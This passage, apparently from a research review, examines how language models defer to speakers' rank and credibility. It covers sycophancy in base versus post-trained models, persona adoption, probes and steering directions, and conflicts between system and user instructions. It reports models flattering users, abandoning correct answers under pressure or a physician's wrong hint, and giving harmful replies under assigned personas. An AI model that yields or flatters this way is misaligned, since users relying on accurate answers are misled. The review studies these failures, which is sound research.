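where h_A and h_B are the two models' activations for the same text. A steering direction v in model A becomes M·v in model B, and a corresponding rule carries probes across.

The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. For example, if chance is 0.50, a model's own probe scores 0.90 and a transferred probe scores 0.84, the transferred probe keeps 0.34/0.40 = 85%. In 11 of 12 comparisons, steering directions kept less of their effect than probes kept of their performance. However, nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive under criteria that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

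If rank works like truthfulness, models from different companies could hold similar information about who is in charge but differ in how that information affects their replies. Sadeghi and Becker didn't test rank. They also used finished assistants, so a close match between models could come from either pretraining or post-training.

### Where models differ

In *Personascope* (June 2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues measured how fully models take on a character. They gave GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B the personas of Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Curie, using system prompts and biographical examples. They used a depth score from 0 to 1 to measure how consistently a model spoke as the character, including when a user asked it to stop acting.

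Claude was an outlier. With a system prompt, its depth score reached 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama. It identified itself as Voldemort 43% of the time, compared with 95% for GPT-4.1. Claude rarely refused the questions about its identity and usually answered them as an assistant. Berczi and colleagues think Anthropic's character and safety training is the likely reason. That would support the view that post-training determines how strongly a model adopts a role, but the three models also have different base models.

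Most configurations had only eight samples per question, and GPT-4.1 judged all the replies, including its own. Scores also depended heavily on wording. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to play a persona scored 0.80 on one question when it was phrased in a leading way and 0.00 when it was phrased openly. The comparison between models is somewhat more reliable because each received the same questions.

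The choice of question also affects how similar models appear. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Voldemort in four ways, and each version gave his name when asked who it was, so a test that asked only about identity would find complete agreement. But when the researchers asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version made with biographical examples refused, while the version made with a system prompt gave advice in character.

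None of these personas tests rank, but models also differ in experiments that do. In *Control Illusion*, GPT-4o-mini tended to side with the chief executive and Claude with the intern. Vijjini and colleagues found that models differed in how much their authority gap shrank when the prompt asked for status to have no effect. Llama-3.1-8B's persuasion gap fell only from 6.1 to 4.9 points, while GPT-5's fell from 2.5 to 0.2. But GPT-5's partners were then hardly ever persuaded, whatever the speaker's rank, so the instruction may have made the model harder to persuade in general instead of indifferent to rank.

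When models respond differently to identical prompts under identical scoring, the differences must involve the models, even if the prompt supplies the cue. These differences are evidence against the idea that shared text gives every finished assistant the same authority gap. Like any comparison of finished models, they don't show where the gap comes from.

### How much agreement should change one's mind

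If models from several companies show the same gap under varied prompts and independent scoring, a peculiarity of one company's training probably didn't cause it. The cause could still be a habit that most companies train into their models, which is much harder to rule out.

Bayes' rule gives a sense of how little agreement may say about the choice between pretraining and post-training. Suppose someone considers the two equally likely sources of an authority gap. If models learned it from human text, the probability that models from four companies agree is, say, 0.9. If post-training produced it, the probability is 0.8, because the companies use similar methods. After seeing the models agree, the probability of the learned-from-text view is

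0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.53.

The result raises a 50% probability only to 53%. Reaching 90% would take 19 independent findings of the same strength, and repeated tests of related models are not independent.

With the same numbers, disagreement between models would be more informative than agreement. Models would disagree with probability 0.1 if the gap comes from text and 0.2 if it comes from post-training, so a clear disagreement would lower the probability of the text explanation from 50% to 33%. A researcher who expects models to agree therefore learns more from an exception such as Claude than from another model that fits the pattern.

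Agreement would be stronger evidence for the learned-from-text view if the models' post-training had less in common. Suppose a researcher chose such models, or made them by cross-tuning, so that the probability of agreement was only 0.3 under the training view but still 0.9 under the learned-from-text view. Agreement would then raise the probability of the learned-from-text view from 50% to 75%.

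## At which stage of training the behaviour appears

Models from different companies may behave alike because they were trained on similar text or had similar post-training, so researchers need to study the two stages separately. They can test one model before and after post-training, or change one stage and keep the rest the same. For speaker authority, such tests suggest that base models already give extra weight to an expert's claim and that post-training often adds to it. The evidence on role authority is less direct, because it comes mainly from studies of biases and character traits.

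### Base models and a professor's answer

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared four base models with nine post-trained versions of them, all with seven or eight billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from four datasets, first without a hint and then with one such as "A professor who specializes in this topic said the answer is B". Other hints credited the answer to the user, a stranger, or a stranger who is nearly always wrong. The researchers read the probability of each answer letter directly, so the base models didn't need to hold a conversation.

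Whether a model changes its answer depends on how far the sentence moves it and on how far ahead its own answer was. Yao and colleagues measure the two separately:

lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = lead without the sentence − lead with the sentence

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested answer 20%, which is a lead of 1.1. A push of 1.5 would change its answer. If an assistant starts with 95% and 1%, its lead is about 4.6, and the same push would not change its answer. Counting changed answers would therefore make the assistant look less deferential, although the professor moved both models equally.

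Post-training multiplied the typical lead by about two to twenty. On the main dataset, the professor's claim moved the base models about one unit more than a neutral sentence that only mentioned the option, while the unreliable stranger's claim moved them about as much as the neutral sentence. The difference between the professor and the stranger was therefore about one unit, which multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by 2.7. The professor's advantage over the neutral sentence grew to between two and four units in the released OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral assistants, but hardly changed in those built on Llama-3.1.

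These results are good evidence that models respond to claimed expertise before post-training. If post-training only rewarded agreement with everyone, it would raise the log odds of agreeing with the professor and the stranger by the same amount, leaving the difference between them unchanged. The wider difference could come from training that treats experts specially, or from a general sharpening of the model's probabilities. Sharpening would stretch every difference, but the Llama-3.1 assistants became firmer without giving the professor a larger advantage.

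Yao and colleagues conclude that base models already rank sources in the same order as the assistants built on them. Their evidence is ten comparisons between pairs of sentences, in which base models and assistants shifted in the same direction in 196 of 200 cases. But only one of the ten compares the professor with a less credible third party, an unreliable stranger who has both a lower rank and a worse record. Most of the others compare wordings, such as "said" and "insisted", or compare a claim with a bare mention. In two of them, the user's insistence moves the models more than the professor does, so rank isn't the only thing that affects them.

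Some of the apparent deference has another cause. The neutral sentence alone produced between half and all of the professor's effect, presumably because a model is more likely to repeat a letter it has just read. An experiment without this comparison would overstate how much base models respond to experts.

Larger base models gave the professor more weight relative to the user. The user's plain claim had 0.5 units more weight than the professor's in the smallest Qwen2.5 base model and 0.5 units less in the largest. But base models of every size failed to discount the unreliable stranger consistently. The discount appeared only in post-trained models, reaching about four units in the larger Qwen2.5 assistants. If models learn authority from text, it is somewhat hard to explain why base models didn't learn this discount, since human text contains plenty of people whose advice others ignore.

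Researchers disagree about how much base models defer. According to Yao and colleagues, a study by Gupta and colleagues found that base models "barely cave" to such cues and concluded that post-training makes models susceptible. Yao and colleagues suggest that the disagreement arises partly from counting changed answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because post-trained models in their own tests changed their answers less often than base models when the claim came with the question.

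*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* gives figures closer to Gupta and colleagues' conclusion. When several invented experts backed the same wrong answer, the models chose it at these rates, with the range covering two versions of the prompt:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.0-8B | 61–62% | 91–96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72–81% | 90–91% |

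The base models' rates are high, but some of those answers would have been wrong even without an expert in the prompt. Every speaker in these prompts was an expert, so the figures don't show whether the models defer more to experts than to other speakers. The increase after tuning could mean that the models defer more to experts specifically, or that they more readily accept any confident claim.

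Evidence from inside Llama-3.1-8B also suggests that post-training strengthens a mechanism the base model already has. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies the attention heads, components that carry information between parts of the text, that contribute most to agreement with a user's opinion. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same in the base model and the assistant. The average effect of the assistant's top ten early heads more than doubled, from 0.051 in the base model to 0.116. The users had no stated rank, so a response to expertise could depend on other heads.

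### Giving in when the user objects

Backing down in conversation seems to have a different origin from deferring to an expert. Yao and colleagues had a user respond to each model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models they could test abandoned 20% or fewer of their correct answers, except that Qwen2.5 abandoned more of those it held loosely. The released assistants abandoned more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones.

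Which stage made models back down depended on the training recipe. Tülu 3 backed down most after instruction tuning and less after preference training, whereas OLMo-2 backed down more with each stage. If a professor objects to a model's answer, the model's reaction would therefore combine a response to expertise that begins in pretraining with a readiness to back down that comes largely from post-training. Having a student make the same objection would help separate the two effects.

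Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed yielding through 741 saved versions of 30 open models, of which 504 came from pretraining. They used short moral accounts, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves, so that every version started from the same answer. The user then disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. Their main measure is

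yielding = P(verdict changes | user disagrees) − P(verdict changes | neutral remark).

In most of the models, yielding appeared before post-training. It typically changed by only 0.11 between the base model and the released one, rising in some models and falling in others. This seems to contradict the result for "Are you sure?", but the methods differ. A model may be more likely to change a verdict that someone else wrote, and an early version of OLMo-3 changed 46% of its verdicts even after the neutral remark.

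The timing also shows that a behaviour in a base model needn't come from ordinary human text. Yielding in OLMo-3 7B rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when its developers introduced instruction data. Anyone who tested only the finished base model would have attributed that rise to pretraining. In Apertus 8B, yielding stayed low throughout pretraining and rose from 0.10 to 0.27 with instruction tuning. K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded in the earliest version the researchers could test.

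Huang and Cai also tried to predict which questions a model yielded on from its earlier versions, using six released models that each shared a base model with at least one other. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the prediction was no better than one based on the earlier version's answers without pressure. Predictions from the base models scored at most 0.15, while those from each model's own preference-trained version scored between 0.85 and 0.98. Predictions from assistants trained in another way from the same base model scored at most 0.44.

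Testing a base model can therefore show roughly how much an assistant will yield overall, but it helps little in predicting when. If deference to rank works similarly, pretraining could produce much of the average authority gap, while post-training determines whether the model defers on a diagnosis, a staffing decision or a legal question. A developer who tested only the average would miss these differences between types of question.

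### Exchanging the instruction data

A base model may respond weakly to a test simply because it doesn't understand the task. Cross-tuning largely avoids this problem because it compares only tuned models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used cross-tuning to find the source of cognitive biases, so their results apply to authority only by analogy.

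The researchers trained each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. Tulu-2 consists of multi-turn conversations, while Flan covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. They trained each pairing of model and dataset three times with different random seeds, which affect the order of the examples and the starting values of the trained weights. To save computing power, they trained a limited set of added weights and used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples.

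They tested the resulting 12 models for 32 biases. For each bias, the model answers a neutral prompt and one with an element that would sway many people. In the test for anchoring, both prompts ask what share of a company's testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure, but one first asks whether it should be more than 74%. The difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the model showed the expected bias. A model's bias vector lists all its scores:

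v = (v₁, v₂, …, v₃₂).

The researchers then grouped the vectors by base model, grouped them again by instruction dataset, and compared how well each grouping separated them. One of their measures is the silhouette score. If a is a model's average distance from the others in its group and b is its average distance from the other group, then

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b).

An average near 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and an average near 0 means they overlap. Itzhak and colleagues also calculated the score for random groups and for groups chosen by k-means, a clustering algorithm that doesn't use information about how the models were trained.

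| Grouping | OLMo and T5, one score per bias | OLMo and T5, one score per scenario | Llama2 and Mistral, one score per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By instruction dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Chosen by k-means | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping the trained models by base model worked better than grouping them by dataset in every comparison. For example, scores for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, changed sign with the base model but barely changed with the dataset. OLMo averaged −0.20 after training on Tulu-2 and −0.23 after training on Flan, while T5 averaged 0.08 and 0.10.

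However, the models separate only weakly by base. With one score per bias, two models with the same base were on average 1.18 apart, compared with 1.33 for two with different bases. The instruction data also had a detectable effect when the researchers used one score per scenario. Pretraining mattered more than the choice of instruction dataset, but most of the variation between models had other sources, including the random seed. For example, OLMo's score for status-quo bias after training on Tulu-2 was −0.53, −0.44 or 0.27, depending on the seed. A researcher who trained each combination only once could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the base model.

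OLMo and T5 differ in size and network design as well as in their training text. The check on Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B reduces this problem because those models are more alike. It used six assistants that other developers had fully trained on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. But six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even if the base-model split were the best, that would happen by chance one time in ten.

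Of the 32 biases, the closest to deference to rank is the bandwagon effect, which means adopting a view because others hold it. OLMo's average bandwagon score was 0.09 after training on Tulu-2 and 0.12 after Flan, while T5's was 0.15 after Tulu-2 and 0.01 after Flan. These scores show no clear pattern by base model or dataset, and in three of the four combinations they varied between seeds by about as much as their average. The origin of social influence on a model may therefore be less clear than that of belief bias.

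### What cross-tuning can't detect

Cross-tuning detects only the effects of differences between datasets. If both datasets train a model to obey its prompt, exchanging them can't show how much that training contributes. Suppose one base model has an authority gap of 2 points, another has a gap of 6, and either dataset adds 20. Tuning each model on each dataset will produce four assistants, with gaps of 22, 22, 26 and 26. They will group by base model, even though instruction tuning produced most of the gap in all of them.

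Itzhak and colleagues' own figures show that this is a practical concern. Before tuning, OLMo and T5 showed almost no belief bias on invalid arguments, scoring 0.00 and 0.03. The assistants that their developers built from them scored 0.53 and 0.39. Itzhak and colleagues assume that pretraining leaves a latent bias and that tuning makes it visible, but most instruction data might instead teach the bias. Their clustering test can't distinguish these explanations because it compares models only after tuning.

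The controlled experiment also stopped at instruction tuning, so it did not test preference training, which some researchers consider the main source of deference. To measure the effect of what the two datasets have in common, an experimenter would also need to test the base models or include a dataset that doesn't teach obedience to role prompts.

### Character traits during pretraining

If role-based behaviour draws on characters that a model learned from text, traces of those characters should appear during pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for four character traits (malice, sycophancy, rudeness and humour) in 17 saved versions of OLMo-3 7B.

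Early versions of a model can't follow a system prompt, so the researchers described a character called Alex who had a given trait or its opposite. They then gave the model a situation to continue, such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet. They used another model to check whether each continuation was coherent and fit the description of Alex. They calculated a steering direction for each trait from the continuations that passed, and tested it on neutral prompts.

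Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. They may have existed earlier, because the method can't find a direction until the model writes coherently. The malice trait reached nearly its full effect almost immediately, while humour had barely developed by the end of pretraining.

The directions continued to change considerably. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated) with those at the end of pretraining. This is still a real resemblance, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0. Directions from later versions had more effect on the finished assistant. Instruction tuning weakened only rudeness, while malice and sycophancy weakened during preference training.

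Moskvoretskii and colleagues found broadly similar results in Apertus-8B, although malicious directions extracted before the model had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant. They conclude that pretraining sets the persona and that post-training only adjusts its strength.

The experiments show only that a base model learns to portray a malicious or sycophantic character very early and that its early directions can still influence the assistant. They don't show that the assistant uses those directions when it flatters someone without being steered. To show that, the researchers would need to remove an early direction and check whether ordinary flattery declined. Applying the method to two characters who differ only in rank would also be useful, since a direction for sycophancy may have little to do with a chief physician's readiness to overrule a colleague.

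### The assistant among other characters

*The Assistant Axis*, the study behind the 275 roles that Beckmann and Butlin discuss, examined where the assistant fits among the roles a model can play, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 write five system prompts and combined these with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies. Another model judged how fully each reply expressed the role. The researchers discarded the replies that failed to express it and averaged the activations for the rest to get a role vector. They also averaged the activations for replies in which the model behaved normally.

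The default assistant lies almost at the professional end of the main direction, far from characters such as ghosts. On the other main directions it falls much nearer the middle. The researchers define the Assistant Axis as

axis = average activations of the default assistant − average of the role vectors.

Steering a model away from the assistant along this axis made it more likely to adopt a role fully. Without steering, models given roles such as lawyer or researcher often kept describing themselves as AI. In tests of role authority, a chief physician and a trainee may both be close to the default assistant, so a small difference between their answers could mean that the model is mostly answering as the assistant in both roles.

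Two experiments with base models suggest that much of this structure comes from pretraining. In the first, the researchers fed replies written by the Gemma assistant into its base model, repeated the analysis, and found almost the same main directions. Because the assistant had written the text, this shows that the base model can distinguish these characters when it reads them, but not that it would portray them in the same way.

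The second experiment is more informative about behaviour. The researchers used the axis from the Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B assistants to steer the corresponding base models while the models completed phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant produced more completions about therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and fewer about people with a religious purpose. The researchers infer that the assistant gets much of its character from helpful people in the training text and that post-training adds associations, such as being an AI. These added associations fit Binz and colleagues' finding that post-training makes models less human-like.

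The paper concludes that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant's part of this range of characters. The researchers mean that the assistant is the default, but a prompt or conversation can easily move the model elsewhere. Discussions about coding kept Qwen close to the assistant, while emotional conversations and discussions of AI consciousness moved it away. Prompts that assigned a harmful persona produced harmful replies in 65% to 89% of cases across the three models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the researchers asked the same questions without a persona.

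If a model is only loosely tied to its default assistant character, that would help to explain why a short role prompt can change its behaviour so much. It would not settle whether the new behaviour comes from the character in the prompt or from training to obey the prompt.

### Changing the pretraining text

Researchers can test the influence of pretraining more directly by changing the pretraining text. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued the pretraining of Llama-3-8B on 11 mixtures of specialised text, including legal cases, medical papers, classic literature and computer code, with no instruction or preference data. They then gave each model a personality questionnaire of about 1,000 items covering five traits and compared the average scores.

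The largest change was in extraversion, the trait that includes assertiveness. The original model scored 3.33, while the two models trained on text from software sites such as GitHub scored 2.91. This drop of 0.42 is small compared with the spread of answers to individual items, which had standard deviations of 1.07 to 1.58. If the questionnaire had about 200 items per trait, the drop would still be more than three times its standard error. Such a drop would be unlikely to occur by chance in a single comparison, but it is less convincing here because it was the largest of 55 changes.

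More seriously, the base model may not have been answering the questions meaningfully. A model that chose at random among five options scored from 1 to 5 would average 3.0, with a standard deviation of 1.41. Llama-3-8B's averages ranged from 3.07 to 3.33 and its standard deviations from 1.32 to 1.44. These figures are close enough to random that a change in score might reflect a preference for certain answer letters instead of a change in personality.

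Wang, Zhuang and Liu argue that specific features of the text, such as the proportion of commands, cause the changes. They expected more commands to increase extraversion, but the mixture with the most commands, made up of scientific papers and mathematics, produced an extraversion score of 2.99, lower than the original model's. They suggest that the frequent use of "we" in mathematical writing made the model cooperative instead, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

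Extraversion fell in all 11 models, whether they were trained further on novels, legal cases or code, and the models differed from each other by less than the largest drop from the original model. Much of the change may therefore come from further training in general, or from something the 11 training mixtures had in common, rather than from the subject of the text.

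## Whether models hold a single internal representation of authority

Tests at different stages of training can show when a model starts deferring to rank, but not how the network does it. A model might use one internal signal for authority wherever rank matters, or it might handle a chief physician's role, a professor's opinion and a system message in three separate ways. If there is one signal, a single direction in the activations should separate high rank from low in all three cases, and removing it should shrink the authority gap in each. Researchers haven't yet found such a direction. There is better evidence for a narrower signal that tracks how credible a claim is. This signal affects how models respond to several kinds of speaker, but it works less well when researchers apply it to a different task.

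### A wrong hint from a physician

In the medical test by Joswin and colleagues, a physician's wrong hint cut accuracy to between 15% and 34% in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on questions that each model answered correctly without a hint. All four people in the test suggested the same wrong letter, but hints from those of lower rank changed fewer answers. In Gemma, the chief resident's hint changed 291 answers, the third-year student's 117 and the first-year student's 68.

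The experiment used the "logit lens" to find where in the network the answer changes. This method applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, which shows which letter the model would favour if it stopped there. The physician's letter moved ahead and stayed ahead from layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen. In Gemma, the probabilities before layer 28 were much the same whoever gave the hint. But the logit lens detects only changes that affect the result of the output step, so the speaker's rank could have changed the activations many layers earlier without yet favouring a letter.

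Joswin and colleagues then trained probes to read the correct letter from the model's activations on prompts without a hint, and applied them to prompts with one. On questions where the physician's hint had changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy dropped from above 0.9 to about 0.05 after layer 28, below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four letters. They conclude that the hint erases the correct answer from the model's activations.

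The probes can't establish that by themselves. When the model answers a question correctly without a hint, the correct letter is also the letter it is about to write, so a probe may have learned to predict the model's output. Such a probe would score 100% on these questions without a hint. It would also score 100% where the model resisted the hint, and the real probes came close to that. Where the hint changed the model's answer, it would score 0%, even if the correct answer were still present somewhere in the activations.

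One of the paper's examples counts against the idea that a physician's hint erases a model's medical knowledge. When Gemma reasoned step by step about a diabetic patient, it worked out the same correct urine values with and without the hint, but with the hint it then chose an option that contradicted them. In another example, the reasoning itself went wrong. Qwen attributed a patient's caramel-like odour to a different disease, which made the hinted treatment fit. Joswin and colleagues picked these examples as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often each kind of failure occurs.

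### What happens when researchers average the hints

A general signal for authority should work on any question. To test for one, Joswin and colleagues calculated a vector for each question q,

v_q = h(physician's hint) − h(no hint),

using the activations at the last token of the prompt, in the layer where the hinted letter takes the lead. They added each vector to the activations for the same question without a hint, which changed 63% to 82% of the answers to the hinted letter. When they added the average of all the vectors instead, it changed at most 7%, no better than a random vector. They conclude that the signal is tied to the particular question and that no general "trust more" direction exists.

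The high figure is less impressive than it looks, because

h(no hint) + v_q = h(physician's hint).

Adding a question's own vector replaces one set of activations with the other. The result shows that most of the decision has reached the last token by that layer, but not what the vector contains.

The average vector may have failed because it was added to prompts without a hint. Suppose each vector has a part g that means "trust this speaker" and a part that pushes the model towards the hinted letter. The hinted letter differs between questions, so the second parts could largely cancel in the average, leaving g. Adding g to a prompt without a hint would do nothing useful, because the prompt contains no suggested letter for the model to trust.

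In a second, fairer test, Joswin and colleagues took the average difference between activations under the physician's hint and under the first-year student's, and added it to the activations for prompts in which a student or resident had named a letter. This also had almost no effect. But the test covers only the last token in one layer. If the model takes rank into account when it reads the hint, a change at the last token would come too late to affect that.

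The average difference isn't small, either. In Gemma, the physician's average vector has a length of 61 and the first-year student's about 43, with a cosine similarity of 0.57. The distance between them is therefore

√(61² + 43² − 2 × 61 × 43 × 0.57) ≈ 51,

which is more than the length of the student's vector. Something about the speaker survives averaging. The paper's appendix also reports that a single direction accounts for 91% of the variation among the four speakers' average vectors in Gemma and 82% in Qwen. That sounds like a general scale of authority, but there are only four vectors, and the physician's is far from the other three. One outlier is enough to produce such a figure.

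*Who Endorsed It?*, an earlier paper by two of the same researchers and a colleague, reports that an averaged vector can work. They wrote correct answers in the style of a professor and of a high-school pupil, without naming either, and averaged the difference in activations. Subtracting this vector made a model less likely to follow an expert's wrong endorsement. The vector might represent expertise or confident, technical prose. Either way, the result makes it hard to justify ruling out a general signal on the grounds that one average vector failed at one point in the network.

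### Why another study found no effect of expertise

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) concluded in *When Truth Is Overridden* that models ignore a user's expertise because they don't encode it. They gave seven models exam questions from 57 subjects, each preceded by a statement such as "I believe the right answer is B", where B was wrong. On average, the models agreed with the wrong answer 63.7% of the time. Whether the user also claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert changed that rate by no more than 4.4 percentage points in any model.

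The behavioural result is clear, but the evidence that models don't encode expertise is weak. It comes from the average activations for each type of prompt in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The averages for the three levels of expertise had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.997 with one another, and −0.96 to −0.998 with the average for users who gave only an opinion. Values so close to −1 suggest that the researchers first subtracted the overall average, as the method behind their plots does. With four groups of equal size, the group averages then have to add up to zero:

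opinion only = −(beginner + intermediate + advanced).

If three groups share a sentence that the fourth lacks, the fourth group's direction will be almost opposite to theirs, whether or not the model distinguishes experts from beginners. The beginner and expert directions have a similarity of 0.90, but they are still about 25 degrees apart, and the direction for intermediate users lies between them. A probe trained to tell beginners from experts would be a more direct test.

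Llama-3.1-8B took part in both studies, so differences between the models can't explain why it ignored expertise in one and followed the physician in the other. The prompts differed in several ways:

| | Wang and colleagues | Joswin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the opinion | The user | Someone else |
| Levels of expertise | Beginner, intermediate, advanced | Four stages of a medical career |
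| Field of expertise | Often unrelated to the question | Always medicine |
| Position of the opinion | Before the question | After the answer options |

Joswin and colleagues stress the second difference, arguing that medical titles carry social standing that descriptions of skill lack. But some of the advanced users in the other study were professors and researchers, which are also titles. The mismatch between fields seems a better explanation. A professor of computer science has no special expertise in biology, so it would be sensible for a model to ignore the title there. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the professor specialised in the topic of the question and did influence the models.

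Joswin and colleagues also suggest that models may discount what users say about themselves. Wang and colleagues found that models agreed more with opinions introduced by "I believe" than by "they believe", by 13.6% on average, so models don't generally discount users' opinions. A user's opinion might instead have such a strong effect that a claim of expertise adds little. Neither study varied these features separately.

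The two studies do roughly agree on where the change happens. In Llama, a plain opinion overtook the correct answer at about layer 19, and the physician's hint did so at layer 17. Rank may therefore strengthen a response that any suggestion can produce, rather than work through a separate mechanism.

### Signals for credibility

Kumar and Chopra compared two speakers who endorsed the same wrong answer: a "verified source" and a user claiming to be an expert. For each speaker, they calculated the average change in activations relative to a prompt with no endorsement. The two directions had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.99, which still leave room for a difference. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of c are √(2 − 2c) apart, which is 0.14 when c is 0.99 and 0.45 when c is 0.90.

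That difference turned out to matter. Kumar and Chopra removed each direction in turn and measured the change in how often the model gave the wrong answer, in percentage points:

| Model | Direction removed | Source endorsed the answer | User endorsed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
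| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, each direction mainly controls how the model responds to its own speaker. The separation is less complete in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user about as much as removing the user direction did. In a fourth model, OLMo-2, removing the direction for the default assistant character affected agreement with sources as much as removing the source direction did, so Kumar and Chopra drew no conclusion from that model.

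They suggest that the two directions share a large part that registers an endorsement and differ in a small part that depends on who made it. A further experiment fits this account. They derived a direction by comparing trivia prompts with and without a source's endorsement, then added it during conversations in which a user kept insisting on something false. This raised the rate at which GPT-OSS gave in from 39% to 91%, and the rate for Qwen3.5 from 45% to 63%. The changes in the other three models could have been due to chance. Because the comparison was between an endorsement and none, the direction isn't specific to high rank.

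A more demanding test is to use only the values that the model itself produces. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, gave models a false claim with either strong or weak backing. One prompt says that the grass is "definitely purple", and another calls the same claim an unverified rumour. In each of eight layers, they found the direction s that separated strong from weak backing, using prompts whose claims were true. They then gave each weakly backed claim the value that its strongly backed twin had along that direction:

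h_weak becomes h_weak + (s·h_strong − s·h_weak)s.

The researchers also made the reverse swap. Together, the swaps closed 68% of the gap between strong and weak backing in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B. Swaps along random directions closed almost none of it.

These figures add the effects of both swaps, so a complete exchange would score 200%. If a model accepts the claim 90% of the time with strong backing and 10% with weak backing, closing 68% of that gap could leave the rates at about 63% and 37%, each only a third of the way to the other's starting point. The directions clearly contribute to the choice, but they account for less than half of the effect in all three models.

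The directions also transferred between different kinds of support for a claim. In Qwen and Llama, a direction from prompts about reliable sources affected prompts about cited evidence or majority opinion, and directions from those prompts affected prompts about reliable sources. Shih and colleagues call these "authority directions", but evidence and consensus don't involve rank. The directions probably represent something closer to credibility, and a physician's title may count as one more reason to believe a claim.

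The effect was considerably weaker on a different task. When Qwen answered questions about what objects are made of, directions from the colour questions closed only 9% of the gap, compared with 57% for directions from the material questions. However, when Shih and colleagues took values from the colour prompts and inserted them along the material directions, they closed 68% of the gap. Average values for strong or weak backing worked as well as values from individual prompts. The part that transfers may therefore be little more than a label, "strong" or "weak", which the model stores along a different direction for each kind of question.

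In another pair of tasks, about US states and countries, a direction from one task distinguished strong from weak backing in the other almost perfectly but barely changed the answers. Sadeghi and Becker also found that steering directions usually lost more of their effectiveness than probes did when transferred between models. But Shih and colleagues changed only one layer at a time in the states and countries test, compared with eight in the colour test, so the weaker intervention may explain part of the difference.

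These signals may also be more general in some models than in others. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares agreement on factual questions with agreement on matters of opinion, and finds that Gemma-3-12B's representations of the two are more unified than Llama-3.1-8B's. Several of the studies that argue against a general signal used Llama-3.1-8B, so their results may not hold for other models.

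### System messages and social rank

Zeng studied Llama-3.1-8B using 120,000 prompts with conflicting instructions, expanded from the set in *Control Illusion*. The prompts covered conflicts between system and user messages and that study's three social conflicts, such as a chief executive against an intern. For each kind of conflict, Zeng trained a probe on the activations just before the reply to predict which instruction the model would follow.

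The probes predicted the outcome well, and their accuracy levelled off at about layer 10. The three social probes had similar weights, but the weights of the system-user probe had a cosine similarity of about zero with each of them, as expected for unrelated directions. Because the social probes resembled one another, the method can evidently detect a shared direction when there is one.

But the three social conflicts also share a format, with both instructions in the user's message, so the probes might have detected the position of the winning instruction rather than the reason it won. Llama-3.1-8B also followed the system message in only about 10% of the conflicts in *Control Illusion*. It may therefore have little internal machinery for giving system messages priority, and a model trained heavily in message priority could look quite different.

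Zeng then tried to use the social signal to strengthen the system message. The steering vector was the difference between the average activations in majority-minority conflicts and in system-user conflicts. Zeng tested it with the question "What is the capital of China?" and conflicting instructions to use fewer than five words or more than 30. Replies became shorter whether the system message or the user asked for brevity. Zeng concludes that the vector makes the model follow instructions more closely, regardless of who gives them. A simpler reading is that the vector just shortens replies. Distinguishing the two would require a conflict in which following instructions more closely doesn't mean writing less.

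In the 2026 follow-up, Zeng and colleagues intervened in the attention heads. For each earlier token t, a head has a value vector v_t and a weight a_t, and its output is the sum

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_T v_T.

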